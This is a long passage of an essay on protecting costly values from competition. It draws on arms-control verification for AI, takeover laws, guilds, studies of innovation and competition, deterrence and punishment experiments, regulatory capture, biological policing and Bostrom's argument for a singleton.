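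Inspectors could learn more from inside, but they might also see how a rival's best systems work. Their government could then copy the methods or look for weaknesses to attack. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes are a smaller problem because they would work under a law that could punish leaks, whereas no such law governs both the United States and China. The arrangement at the Soviet missile plant suggests that rivals would do better to agree on a few facts that matter and build tools that reveal only those.

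Violating a limit on AI could also matter much more than violating most arms treaties did. A few extra warheads make little difference to a country that already faces 1,550. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because the first hidden weapon changes the balance more than the hundred-and-first. A ban on superintelligence is like a limit of zero. A slower pace might be easier to verify, but only if neither side can get far enough ahead between checks to make retaliation useless.

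The two governments may have little time to work this out. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The treaty on medium-range missiles took about seven years from the first talks to the signing. So far the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this, but it places no limits on AI.

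Preparing to verify limits may matter more than agreeing on them early. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to develop verification measures now, and in their letter, the employees ask for tools before they ask for a slowdown. The history of nuclear arms control supports this order. In 1964 the superpowers couldn't agree on a freeze, but by 1972 they had satellites that made a similar limit possible.

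## What is the protected slack spent on?

The Washington Naval Treaty helped the United States cut its naval spending by about half, but it didn't specify how Congress should use the savings. Most limits on competition don't specify this either. The slack may go to the values the limit was meant to protect, or to investments that take years to pay off. But insiders may also keep it, or managers may use it to avoid difficult work.

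A limit is most likely to serve its purpose when it directly provides what it is meant to protect, as closing shops on Sunday gives their staff the day off. Money from a limit is much easier to divert. For example, much of the profit from fishing quotas went to whoever received the first shares.

### The quiet life

The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) tested this idea on American managers. Managers who run a company badly risk a hostile takeover, in which someone buys the company against their wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed laws that made these takeovers harder to finance. Under these laws, a buyer couldn't merge with the company or sell its assets for three to five years unless the board had agreed in advance.

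The laws applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, it protected only the first company's managers, while changes in New York's economy affected both factories.

After the laws passed, wages in the protected companies rose by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for white-collar workers. The companies closed or sold fewer old plants, with the rate falling by about two percentage points from roughly 9% a year. They also built or bought fewer new plants, with that rate falling by about two points from roughly 7%. The companies didn't grow, and their productivity and return on capital fell. The managers apparently cared more about avoiding hard decisions than about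 expanding their companies.

Workers whose plant stayed open might not call this waste. Competition can take away job security and better pay, and keeping them may justify lower productivity. But managers decided who benefited. White-collar staff got the largest raises, and head offices hired more people.

The laws may have mattered less than these results suggest. Karpoff and Wittry pointed out in 2018 that many companies could already block a takeover with a "poison pill", which dilutes the buyer's stake by letting other shareholders buy discounted shares. Protection can also help companies. *CEO Pay Redux*, a legal article on executive pay, cites recent studies in which protecting boards from takeover raised a company's value, perhaps because secure managers are more willing to make investments that pay off slowly.

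### What guilds did with their privileges

For centuries, anyone practising a trade in most European towns needed a licence from the trade's guild, an association of people in that trade. Supporters argued that this protection from competition paid for things a free market would neglect. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argues that guilds taught skills that workers could take elsewhere and let inventors profit temporarily from their ideas.

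Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, concludes that guilds mainly enriched their members and shared the gains with the rulers who enforced their privileges. Guilds inspected their members' work, but their penalties were usually too mild to deter bad work, and some inspections served to keep prices up. In 1661 a German guild refused to put its seal on Jacob Zeyher's cloth, complaining that it was terrible and very cheap, though Zeyher replied that his customers in Offenburg wanted it that way.

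New guild masters often lacked the training too. Fewer than a tenth of new masters in the ribbon-makers' guild of Rouen had served a guild apprenticeship. More than half were masters' sons who had not served one, and a third had obtained special "privileges", which guilds commonly sold. In sixteenth-century Paris, the grocers' guild charged a trained worker about nine years' wages to become a master.

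Ogilvie's best evidence comes from trades that had guilds in some places but not others. Yorkshire built Europe's most successful worsted industry without guild inspections, because merchants and customers judged the cloth when they bought it. Leiden restricted or banned its textile guilds and introduced hundreds of new fabrics between 1580 and 1797. These places differed in other ways, but their success is hard to explain if guilds were necessary for skill or invention.

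Prak, Crowston and colleagues (2020) challenge part of this picture in *Access to the Trade*, using records of more than 100,000 masters in 27 towns, mostly from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Most masters were either immigrants or locals with no father in the guild, so guilds weren't generally closed family businesses. But a guild that admits outsiders can still keep prices high by limiting the number of masters. One Paris guild of metal engravers allowed only 20 in a city of half a million, and its prices would have depended more on that limit than on where the masters came from. Nearly all guilds also excluded women from full membership.

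### Does protection pay for research?

Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that companies need some protection from competition to profit from new ideas. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate, because it already earns a large profit and would partly be replacing its own product. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combined the two arguments.

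In their model, a company's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit before and after. Suppose two companies share a market and earn these profits, in millions of dollars:

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's profit when they are level | 10 | 2 |
| Leader's profit when one is ahead | 15 | 12 |
| Laggard's profit when one is ahead | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from pulling ahead | 5 | 10 |
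| Gain from catching up | 10 | 2 |

Stronger competition doubles the reward for pulling ahead but leaves little reward for catching up. When competition is weak, laggards soon catch up, so most industries have evenly matched rivals, and more competition would make them innovate more. When competition is already strong, one firm soon pulls ahead and its rivals stay behind, so more competition mostly discourages the laggards. Innovation should therefore first rise and then fall as competition increases.

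Aghion and colleagues found that innovation rose and then fell as competition increased, using data on 311 British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profits were relative to sales. Innovation peaked where profits were about 5% of sales, close to the level in the sample's typical industry. The pattern held when they used privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation hadn't caused.

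Later studies disagree with each other. Griffith and Van Reenen's *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021) reviews several that support the hump, along with American data in which innovation only fell as competition rose and Spanish data in which it rose. They conclude that the hump has held up reasonably well, but that on average more competition tends to go with more innovation. Griffith worked on the original study, so she isn't a neutral judge.

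The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalyzed the British data in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”* (2025). He found the same hump with a more flexible method, but only by assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. In an earlier version, he also doubted that patent counts measure innovation well and noted that the curves explain very little of the variation in patents. The hump is therefore a poor guide to how much protection any particular industry needs.

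Cartels offer another test, because competition weakens when they form and returns when they break up. *Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation* (Kang, 2025) covers all 461 known non-financial cartel cases in the United States from 1975 to 2016. Colluding companies filed 28% more patents and spent 16% more on research and development than companies in neighbouring markets. They also patented in a wider range of technologies. These differences faded after the cartels ended.

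Extra cash explains at least a quarter of the increase, according to Kang, and managers' confidence in future profits may explain the rest. The effect was strongest in fast-growing industries where companies already patented a lot, so protection seems to increase research mainly where there are promising ideas to pursue. Companies may have been more likely to collude when they expected a profitable period, which would make the effect look larger than it was. Their customers paid for the research through higher prices but had no say in what the companies studied.

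### Bell Labs

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is a famous example of research funded by a monopoly. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and Claude Shannon founded information theory there. AT&T had few competitors and could recover much of the cost through telephone charges, so it could wait decades for results.

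The monopoly also gave AT&T reasons to hold inventions back. Tim Wu describes in *The Master Switch* (2010) how a Bell Labs engineer built a working answering machine in the 1930s. AT&T shelved it, partly because it feared that people would use the telephone less if someone could record their calls.

In 1956 AT&T settled a government lawsuit that had threatened to break it up. It kept its telephone monopoly but agreed to stay out of most other businesses and to license nearly 8,000 existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares later citations of these patents with citations of similar patents. Other companies' inventions based on AT&T's patents increased by about 17%, and young, small companies accounted for much of the rise. But they did not increase in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut competitors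 out.

AT&T's monopoly paid for valuable research but limited others' use of it. The settlement opened patents on work AT&T had already paid for, so the study can't show how much AT&T would have invented if it had always expected to give its patents away. A monopoly also gets credit for almost every advance in its field because almost nobody else works there, and we can't observe what a more competitive telephone industry would have invented.

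### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

In *This is the Dream Time*, Robin Hanson expected selection to remove most slack eventually. In the more recent *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that weak selection is already letting cultures go wrong.

Hanson says people copy most of their norms from others without knowing why those norms work. This can still produce useful norms if there are many cultures and those with harmful norms shrink or disappear. But trade, travel and mass media have merged thousands of local cultures into a few large ones, and peace, wealth and medicine let a culture survive mistakes that would once have destroyed it. Norms also change faster now, partly because activists campaign to change them. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, and thinks it will usually be harmful because most random changes to something that works make it worse. He worries much less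 about company cultures, since there are many companies and badly run ones still fail.

His main example is that birth rates have fallen below the level that keeps a population stable. He expects insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, to replace the mainstream. If such a group starts at 1% of the population, keeps its children, and doubles every generation while everyone else declines by a third, it will make up 45% of the population after four generations and 71% after five.

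The best reply is that a habit can help a culture spread without being good for the people in it. Selection favoured early farmers over healthier foragers, and it has often favoured conquerors. Hanson calls a norm maladaptive if it hurts a culture's chances of survival and growth, but costly values often do that. People can also correct mistakes without waiting for their culture to die out. Smoking declined in many countries because researchers showed it was deadly and campaigners persuaded governments to act.

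This reply is weaker for birth rates. A culture that keeps shrinking eventually can't protect anything it values, and noticing the problem hasn't been enough to solve it. South Korea has spent heavily to encourage births for about two decades, yet its birth rate is still among the lowest in the world. But expensive housing, long working hours and better contraception might explain much of the decline without Hanson's theory.

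### Directing slack to its purpose

One way to direct slack is to earmark it, which means granting protection on condition that the recipient uses the slack for a stated purpose. This is hard to enforce when the slack is money. Suppose a company already spends $60 million a year on research, and a government gives it protection worth $50 million on condition that it spends at least $50 million on research. The company can meet the condition without changing anything. The government would have to require extra research, which means working out how much the company would have done anyway. The case for earmarking is therefore stronger where inspectors can see the result, such as whether a shop is shut, than where they have to trace money.

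A condition also needs a believable threat behind it. In the Dutch town of 's-Hertogenbosch, the butchers' guild had a fixed number of stalls and admitted members' relatives as toddlers. In 1770 the authorities let in outside sellers because the garrison commander complained that butchers were overcharging his soldiers. Prak and colleagues report that the guild later regained its privileges on condition that its members restrained their prices. The butchers had good reason to take this condition seriously because the authorities had already opened the market once.

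Open entry has the best historical support as a way to stop insiders from keeping the gains. Ogilvie describes how the wool industry in Brno began growing rapidly in the 1760s, after the weavers' guilds lost control over entry and production methods. When some Dutch towns made their guilds easier to join in the 1750s, many poorer people joined, especially women. Other changes may have contributed in each case, but similar growth followed in several other places. Similarly, the Bell patents led to more invention only where new companies could enter the market.

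But open entry can destroy the slack it is meant to spread. In the earlier fishing example, boats kept joining a fishery with a capped catch until nobody made a profit. Entry does less harm when the rule protects time or safety and binds newcomers too. For example, if all shops must close on Sundays, a new shop doesn't take away its neighbours' day off.

An expiry date limits how long insiders can benefit. Patents usually last 20 years from the application, after which anyone may use the invention. Griffith and Van Reenen think abolishing patents would go too far, because industries such as pharmaceuticals probably couldn't flourish without them. The case for some time limit is strong, but there is much less evidence on how long protection should last. Beneficiaries also lobby for extensions. In 1998, Congress added 20 years to American copyrights, including those on existing works, even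 though a longer term could not encourage anyone to create those works.

An expiry date suits protection that should eventually pay for itself, such as a tariff that gives carmakers time to improve. It is riskier for values that will never be profitable, such as care for people who can't work, because competition will still threaten them when the protection ends. A regular review would be safer for these values if the protection continued by default unless legislators voted to remove it, but this would also make it easier for insiders to keep a limit that no longer served its purpose.

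## What does enforcement cost, and do enforcers themselves face competition?

Enforcing a limit uses up some of the slack that the limit creates. It also gives enforcers power that they can sell or abuse, and they may lose out to rivals who spend nothing on enforcement.

### The price of deterrence

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People break a law if they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money lawfully. Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *p* the probability that inspectors catch the cheat, and *f* what the penalty costs the cheat. Someone who cares only about the average result will obey if

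*p* × *f* > *g*.

In the earlier fishery, each of the 40 boats makes a profit of $40,000 a year. If an owner can make another $15,000 by landing fish off the books, and a court can't collect more than $150,000 from any owner, inspectors have to catch more than 10% of cheats to make cheating unprofitable on average. If a dishonest buyer offers to take twice as much fish, the gain rises to $30,000 and inspectors have to catch more than 20%.

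Suppose also that each percentage point added to the chance of detection costs $1,000 a year per boat. Deterring cheating then costs a quarter of the fishery's profit in the first case and half in the second. If cheating were worth $60,000, deterring it would cost the entire profit.

Raising penalties seems cheaper than hiring more inspectors, who need wages, because a fine costs society little when someone else receives the money. Becker shows that if offenders care only about the chance of being punished multiplied by the size of the punishment (*p* × *f*), the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely heavily. He thinks this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to combine harsh punishments with a low chance of capture.

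In practice, judges and juries may refuse to convict if the penalty seems excessive. Cheats can't pay fines larger than their wealth, and prison costs the public money as well as hurting the prisoner. Offenders also seem to respond more to a percentage rise in the chance of capture than to an equal rise in the penalty. In Becker's model this means they like risk, though people who rarely think about distant punishments might behave the same way.

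Becker's approach implies that some cheating is worth tolerating, because catching the last few offenders can cost more than the harm they do. That is reasonable for limits on halibut fishing, but not for an arms limit that a single breach could destroy, because a successful cheat may never face the penalty.

### Who pays to punish?

Rivals without a government above them have to punish cheats themselves. Each is then tempted to keep the rule but leave the burden of punishing to others, which is called the second-order free-rider problem.

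In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested whether people punish anyway. They put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common project, which paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. If everyone contributed everything, each member earned 32 tokens. If one member contributed nothing while the others contributed everything, that member earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

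The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also pay to punish one another. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more.

If the three contributors each spend two tokens punishing the free-rider, the free-rider ends up with 17.6 tokens and they keep 22 each. But if one of them holds back and lets the other two punish, the free-rider still ends up with 26.4, less than the 32 available by contributing, and the contributor who held back keeps 24. If all three hold back for this reason, nobody punishes the free-rider.

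Many of the students did punish, and contributions rose sharply:

| Average contribution (out of 20 tokens) | No punishment, all rounds | Punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students in the reshuffled groups had almost no chance of benefiting from an offender's better behaviour later, so self-interest can't explain why they punished. *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2003), a later paper by the same two economists, attributes such punishment to negative emotions towards free-riders. According to *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (Weber, Weisel and Gächter, 2018), even people who like to free-ride may punish others.

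The punishment lowered earnings until the fourth round in groups that stayed together, and until the last two rounds in reshuffled groups. By the end, it had raised earnings by roughly 20% in the stable groups and 10% in the reshuffled ones.

Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners Don't Punish*, found no such gain when the person punished could retaliate. They had 104 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. In some sessions, a player could also pay 1 unit to make the other lose 4. This option raised cooperation from 21% of choices to 52% in one version of the game and from 43% to 60% in another, but average earnings didn't change significantly.

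The students who punished most earned least, and in one version the top five earners never punished. When a partner defected, high earners tended to defect in return, while low earners were more likely to pay to punish them, which sometimes provoked retaliation. So punishers didn't earn less just because they had met worse partners.

Defecting in return works well between two players because it hurts only the offender. In a larger group, such as the thousand fish farmers, it hurts everyone, so Dreber and colleagues may understate the value of targeted punishment in such groups. But their result still suggests that if people copy whoever earns most, punishers will become rarer and the rules they enforce will weaken.

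Individuals can also punish the wrong people. In a 2008 study, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar group game in 16 cities, and in some of them participants punished generous contributors about as heavily as free-riders.

### Paying in advance

Groups can instead fund enforcement before anyone cheats, as taxpayers fund a police force. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares this approach with punishment by individuals in a model where players copy those who earn more.

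Each player can contribute an amount *c*, which the game multiplies by *r* and divides among the other players. A player can also pay *G* into a punishment fund beforehand, or stay out of the game and receive a fixed income. If everyone contributes and pays into the fund, each earns

(*r* − 1)*c* − *G*.

In the simulations, *r* is 3, *c* is 1 and *G* is 0.7, so each player earns 1.3. Individual punishers would earn 2, because they spend nothing when nobody cheats. The fund therefore uses up about a third of the gains from cooperation even when it has no one to punish.

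The advantage of an enforcement fund is that it has a record of who paid, so it can punish non-payers as well as cheats. When enforcement is left to individuals and everyone contributes to the project, someone who would punish a cheat looks exactly like someone who wouldn't. People who wouldn't punish can then spread unnoticed until cheats face no danger.

If nobody punishes people who don't help with enforcement, individual punishers make up about 95% of a population of 100 in the long run. If individual punishers and contributors to the punishment fund both penalise these people, the fund's contributors take over completely. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

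In this model, neither kind of punishment becomes established unless players can refuse to join the game. When they can, players drop out once free-riders have taken over, and a few contributors can then start again. If participation is compulsory, free-riders take over for good. The result therefore applies less well to rival states, which can leave a treaty but can't stop sharing an atmosphere or living within range of one another's missiles.

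### Buying the enforcer

A standing fund needs somebody to run it, and Sigmund and colleagues leave open how to keep that person honest. The deterrence condition applies to inspectors too. An owner who faces a $150,000 fine would pay an inspector almost that much to ignore the violation. If a corrupt inspector has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty must cost the inspector more than $750,000 to deter the bribe. Doubling the owner's fine doubles this figure, so harsher fines can make it more expensive to keep inspectors honest. Becker and George Stigler suggested in 1974 that governments pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would be a serious loss.

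Companies can also influence a regulator legally. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because it can keep out new competitors and keep prices high. When regulated parties steer their regulator for their own benefit, it is usually called regulatory capture.

Suppose a rule costs each of 10 million customers $2 a year and gives five companies $4 million each. Few customers would spend an afternoon studying the rule to save $2, but each company could profitably spend millions defending it. Stigler found a pattern of this kind in American truck weight limits in the 1930s. States where many farmers used trucks tended to allow heavier ones, as did states where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

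Costly values are especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure. Fishing companies can send lobbyists to a hearing about quotas, but future fishers and the fish themselves can't. People who need lifelong care may have relatives to speak for them, but they rarely have as much money as the taxpayers who don't want to pay for that care.

Capture isn't always permanent. The Civil Aeronautics Board let no new airline join the major American carriers for 40 years after 1938. In 1978 Congress passed a law to end the board's control of fares and routes, although most of the large airlines opposed the change. Stigler's theory explains the board's exclusion of new airlines better than it explains the 1978 law.

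### Policing among animals and cells

If corrupt enforcers earn more than honest ones, it is unclear why honest enforcement would survive. Biologists face a similar puzzle, because an animal that polices its group gives up some of its own fitness while its neighbours share the benefit. In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, Frank (1995) proposed a model of how policing could spread anyway.

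Let *z* be how hard an individual competes for a larger share of the group's resources, *a* how much it invests in policing the others, and *c* the cost of each unit of policing. Let Z and A be the group's averages of *z* and *a*. Leaving out any direct cost of competing, an individual's reproductive success is

(1 − *ca*) × [A + (1 − A)*z*/Z] × [1 − (1 − A)Z].

The first factor is the strength an individual has left after policing. The second is its share of the resources, which depends less on competing when policing is strong. The third is the group's output, which falls as more competition goes unpoliced.

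Let *r* be the average relatedness between an individual and its group, including itself. In a group of ten unrelated individuals, *r* is 0.1. Without policing, competition rises to 1 − *r* and output falls to *r*, so this group produces a tenth of what it could.

Policing spreads from nothing if

*c* < 1 − *r*.

An individual that makes a small investment in policing loses *c* per unit and raises the group's average investment by *r* per unit, where *r* is relatedness within the group. Each unit of average investment raises output by a proportion of (1 − *r*)/*r*, so the individual gains 1 − *r* for each unit it invests. Policing therefore benefits the individual if *c* is below 1 − *r*. This threshold is 0.9 among ten strangers but only 0.25 in a group with a relatedness of 0.75, because close relatives already restrain themselves and policing has less to add.

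This is encouraging for rivals who care nothing for one another, but it depends on competition being ruinous. If even the fiercest competition (*z* = 1, its maximum) destroyed only half the group's output, policing would spread among ten strangers only if *c* were below 0.1.

Frank (1996) added small differences in strength between individuals. Policing takes a smaller share of a strong individual's resources, so the strong do most of it and the weak soon stop. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, warns that a group that loses its policing could be worse off than one that never had any, and compares it to a deep-sea fish that explodes at the surface. This could happen when competing takes few resources. Individuals under heavy policing may then compete harder, because part of their effort goes into evading the police.

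Honeybees are a well-studied example. Workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. On Frank's measure, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2, and her average relatedness to other workers' sons is

1/4 + 1/(2*n*),

where *n* is the effective number of males that fathered the workers. If the queen mated once, this comes to 0.75 and workers should favour one another's sons. If she mated with ten males, it is 0.3 and they should favour hers. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, and workers kill about 98% of the eggs that other workers lay.

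The policing also wastes few of the queen's eggs. Data from *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* show that over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers mistakenly removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs from cells for males and 4.1% from cells for workers. The queen replaced most of them within three days.

Policing seems to deter workers from laying eggs, as well as removing the eggs they lay. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared honeybees with nine species of wasps and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species with more effective policing. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) explains that good policing can remove any reason to lay, because the eggs would die. Relatedness may not be the only reason for policing, though. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists have neglected the harm that worker reproduction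 does to the colony.

Honeybee workers police one another, so there is no separate police force to capture, but outsiders can still evade this policing. Since 1990, a line of Cape honeybee workers has invaded the colonies of other honeybees in South Africa. The invaders' eggs largely escape policing, and the colonies dwindle and die.

Cancer is a similar failure inside a body. *Principles of cooperation across systems* lists five kinds of cooperation that cancer cells abandon: limiting their own growth, dying when they should, dividing labour, sharing resources and maintaining their surroundings. Immune cells destroy some cancer cells, but they can become cancerous too, as in many leukaemias and lymphomas.

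Selection inside the body is fast, because a single cell needs only 30 doublings to produce about a billion descendants. But most cancers die with their hosts, and animals with poor defences tend to leave fewer offspring, so selection between animals favours better policing. *Cancer across the tree of life* notes that complex multicellular life has evolved independently at least seven times, which means that ways of suppressing cheating cells have too.

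### Competition between states

The biologist Richard Alexander argued that competition between groups shaped human societies in much the same way. In Frank's description of Alexander's theory, groups that limited conflict among their own members did better against other groups. Alexander thought this helped explain monogamy, which spread the chance of having children more evenly among the young men a group needed as warriors.

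On this theory, a group restrains its members because restraint helps it fight. The sociologist Charles Tilly made a related argument about states in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers needed money for war, so they built administrations that could count people, collect taxes and borrow. Rulers who raised too little risked losing their territory to those who raised more. Tilly estimated elsewhere that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

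Competition from other states threatens a government that protects slack by holding back its own economy. If its economy grew even one percentage point a year more slowly than a neighbour's, the neighbour could eventually afford a much larger army.

War doesn't always select against costly values, though. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that the mass wars of the twentieth century led governments to tax the rich heavily, because people thought it unfair to conscript men but spare wealth. This support for fairness may weaken if armies need fewer soldiers.

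Tilly's critics think he exaggerated the importance of war. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), Hendrik Spruyt points out that city-states and leagues of trading towns competed with kingdoms for centuries. He argues that sovereign states won partly because they could standardise weights and coinage and make commitments to one another. Scott Abramson (2017) found that small states remained common in Europe long after the military changes that supposedly made them unviable. Miguel Centeno's *Blood and Debt* (2002) shows that wars in nineteenth-century Latin America often left governments with debts rather than stronger administrations.

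Conquest has also become much less common. Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that states have rarely disappeared by force since 1945, and she credits a norm against conquest. Somebody still has to enforce that norm. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out the next year at a cost of about $61 billion. As in Frank's model, the strongest party did most of the policing, but here other countries paid about $54 billion of the cost.

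### Guarding the enforcer

An enforcer can fail because a rival outside its reach overpowers it, a faction inside takes it over, or its aims gradually change.

Rotating officials works mainly against factions. An inspector and a boat owner who meet every year can keep a corrupt bargain going because each would lose future gains by breaking it, just as rivals can keep an honest one. If a new inspector comes each year, the owner has to risk offering a bribe to a stranger. Klaus Abbink (2004) tested this in a laboratory game and found that changing the pairs significantly reduced bribery. But rotation also sacrifices experience, and it can't stop a gradual change in aims if every new official shares the new aims.

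Dividing power among several bodies makes it harder for one faction to seize control, and it can slow a change in aims if all the bodies have to agree. It can also leave a state exposed to foreign rivals. From 1652, a single deputy in Poland's parliament could end a session and cancel everything passed in it. Nobles valued this as protection against a tyrannical king, but foreign powers could paralyse the country by bribing one deputy. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves.

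Mutual monitoring can expose a corrupt official or a faction early, particularly when the monitors answer to the people they protect, as in most of the successful commons. It is much less useful against a change that everyone goes along with. In Fehr and Gächter's stable groups, members punished those who contributed less than the others, and how much the others gave had no significant effect on the punishment. Contributions rose in that experiment, but people who punish this way could also enforce a falling standard.

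A written constitution gives monitors a more fixed standard to check against. But Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that half of national constitutions last less than about 19 years. More speculatively, designers could build the standard into a machine, as some writers propose for AI enforcers aboard space probes.

None of these safeguards would stop a stronger neighbour. Monitoring between states can give warning of an attack, but the threatened state still needs allies or a strong defensive advantage to survive it. A singleton would have no neighbours, and Bostrom claims that only a singleton can escape selection at this higher level.

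## Could a single dominant authority preserve costly values?

Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that if unguided competition would eventually remove everything people value, only a singleton (a single dominant authority) could prevent it. He sees no strong reason to believe that competition will or won't have this result, but he thinks past progress is poor evidence that it won't. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before it produced intelligent observers, the observers on the remaining planets would look back on a long record of progress.

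### Wealth with nobody to enjoy it

Bostrom's main example involves uploads, which are computer emulations of people's brains. An upload could save money by renting specialised modules to do its accounts, then to handle language, and eventually to make its decisions. Uploads that insisted on doing these things themselves would lose out to more efficient ones. The economy might end up full of clever modules, with no conscious minds left to benefit from the wealth. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious, but selection favours those who do nothing but repetitive work.

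One reason for hope is that evolution has produced plenty of behaviour that looks useless, such as joking, dancing and writing poetry. These may survive because they are costly signals. Only a healthy peacock can grow a huge tail, and a good joke may show that someone is clever. Bostrom doubts that their value as signals will protect them for long. Uploads copy themselves, so they don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities with much less effort than the upload would need to prove them by writing poems.

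He admits that a mind structured roughly like a human one might be the most efficient kind, in which case the rented modules would not outcompete it. Nobody knows enough about minds to rule this out.

### Changing what competition rewards

A government could try to prevent ruthlessly efficient agents from arising. Encryption and careful checking could stop random copying errors, but new traits can also emerge when minds learn, add abilities or combine modules. Preventing every dangerous trait might require a ban on experimentation. Some people alive today would also willingly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them.

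He therefore prefers to change what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep the traits people value. This would cost less than a ban, because outsourcing would continue wherever it was most useful. The government wouldn't need to get rid of every unfeeling machine, since many would be harmless and some would make everyone richer.

Bostrom gives several reasons why people may not be able to protect these traits by spending their own money on them. More productive agents could rob the others or buy laws that favour themselves. Values can also change from one generation to the next. And if a million people want worthwhile lives to exist in the distant future, each has a reason to let the others pay.

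Suppose the groups growing at 3% and 2% a year start with equal wealth, and each year the government taxes 0.5% of the faster group's wealth and gives it to the slower group, which reinvests it. Both groups then grow at 2.5%, and the slower one keeps half of the total wealth for as long as the tax lasts.

Suppose a neighbouring country starts with the same total wealth, has no such tax and grows at 3%. It will be 63% richer than the first country after one century and 11 times as rich after five. The first country has protected its slower group from competition at home but may lose everything to its neighbour. A government that foresaw this might abolish the tax long before the neighbour became dangerous.

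With uploads, competition could erode costly values much faster. If one upload's copies doubled in number every week, they would outnumber today's human population in 33 weeks. A single dominant authority could keep those values because it would have no rival to overtake it.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as an authority that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Either a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could have these powers. A superintelligent machine might use them only to enforce a few basic rules, so that people hardly noticed it in daily life.

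A moral code could also be a singleton. If its followers can tell who follows it and treat one another better than outsiders, then outsiders have a reason to adopt it, just as countries outside a climate club have a reason to join. If everyone adopts the code, it might coordinate the whole world without a central government.

This broad definition makes Bostrom's conclusion less drastic than it sounds. He counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so his argument allows for a treaty between rivals, as long as they can enforce it indefinitely. He also considers a war in which agents bind themselves permanently to one coalition or another, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. Some agents with costly values might join the winning side and be safe forever. He counts the winning coalition as a singleton too, but considers war a wasteful and dangerous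 way to form one.

### Three ways to escape selection

Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage. Of these, defensive advantage is the clearest alternative to a singleton, because it lets groups ignore their rivals without any common authority.

No state has ever ruled the whole world, but a world government might be the natural end of a long trend from small bands to cities, empires and superpowers. Bostrom cites this trend, and he thinks a singleton is more likely than not. Assadi adds that a world government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for about 0.1% of the billion years or so that Earth may remain habitable.

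Countries might create a world government voluntarily, or one might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take the United States or China from about 15% to 95%. If either country outgrew everyone else by the same factor as Britain did, its share would reach only about 75%, though that might still be enough to conquer the rest.

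Strong coordination would be easier if people came to want the same things. Some political disagreements are really about facts, such as which policies reduce poverty, and better evidence might settle them. Growing wealth could also make conflict less attractive, because rich people usually value an extra dollar less than poor people do. But Assadi points out that this tendency is part of present human psychology. Competition may favour agents who never feel they have enough.

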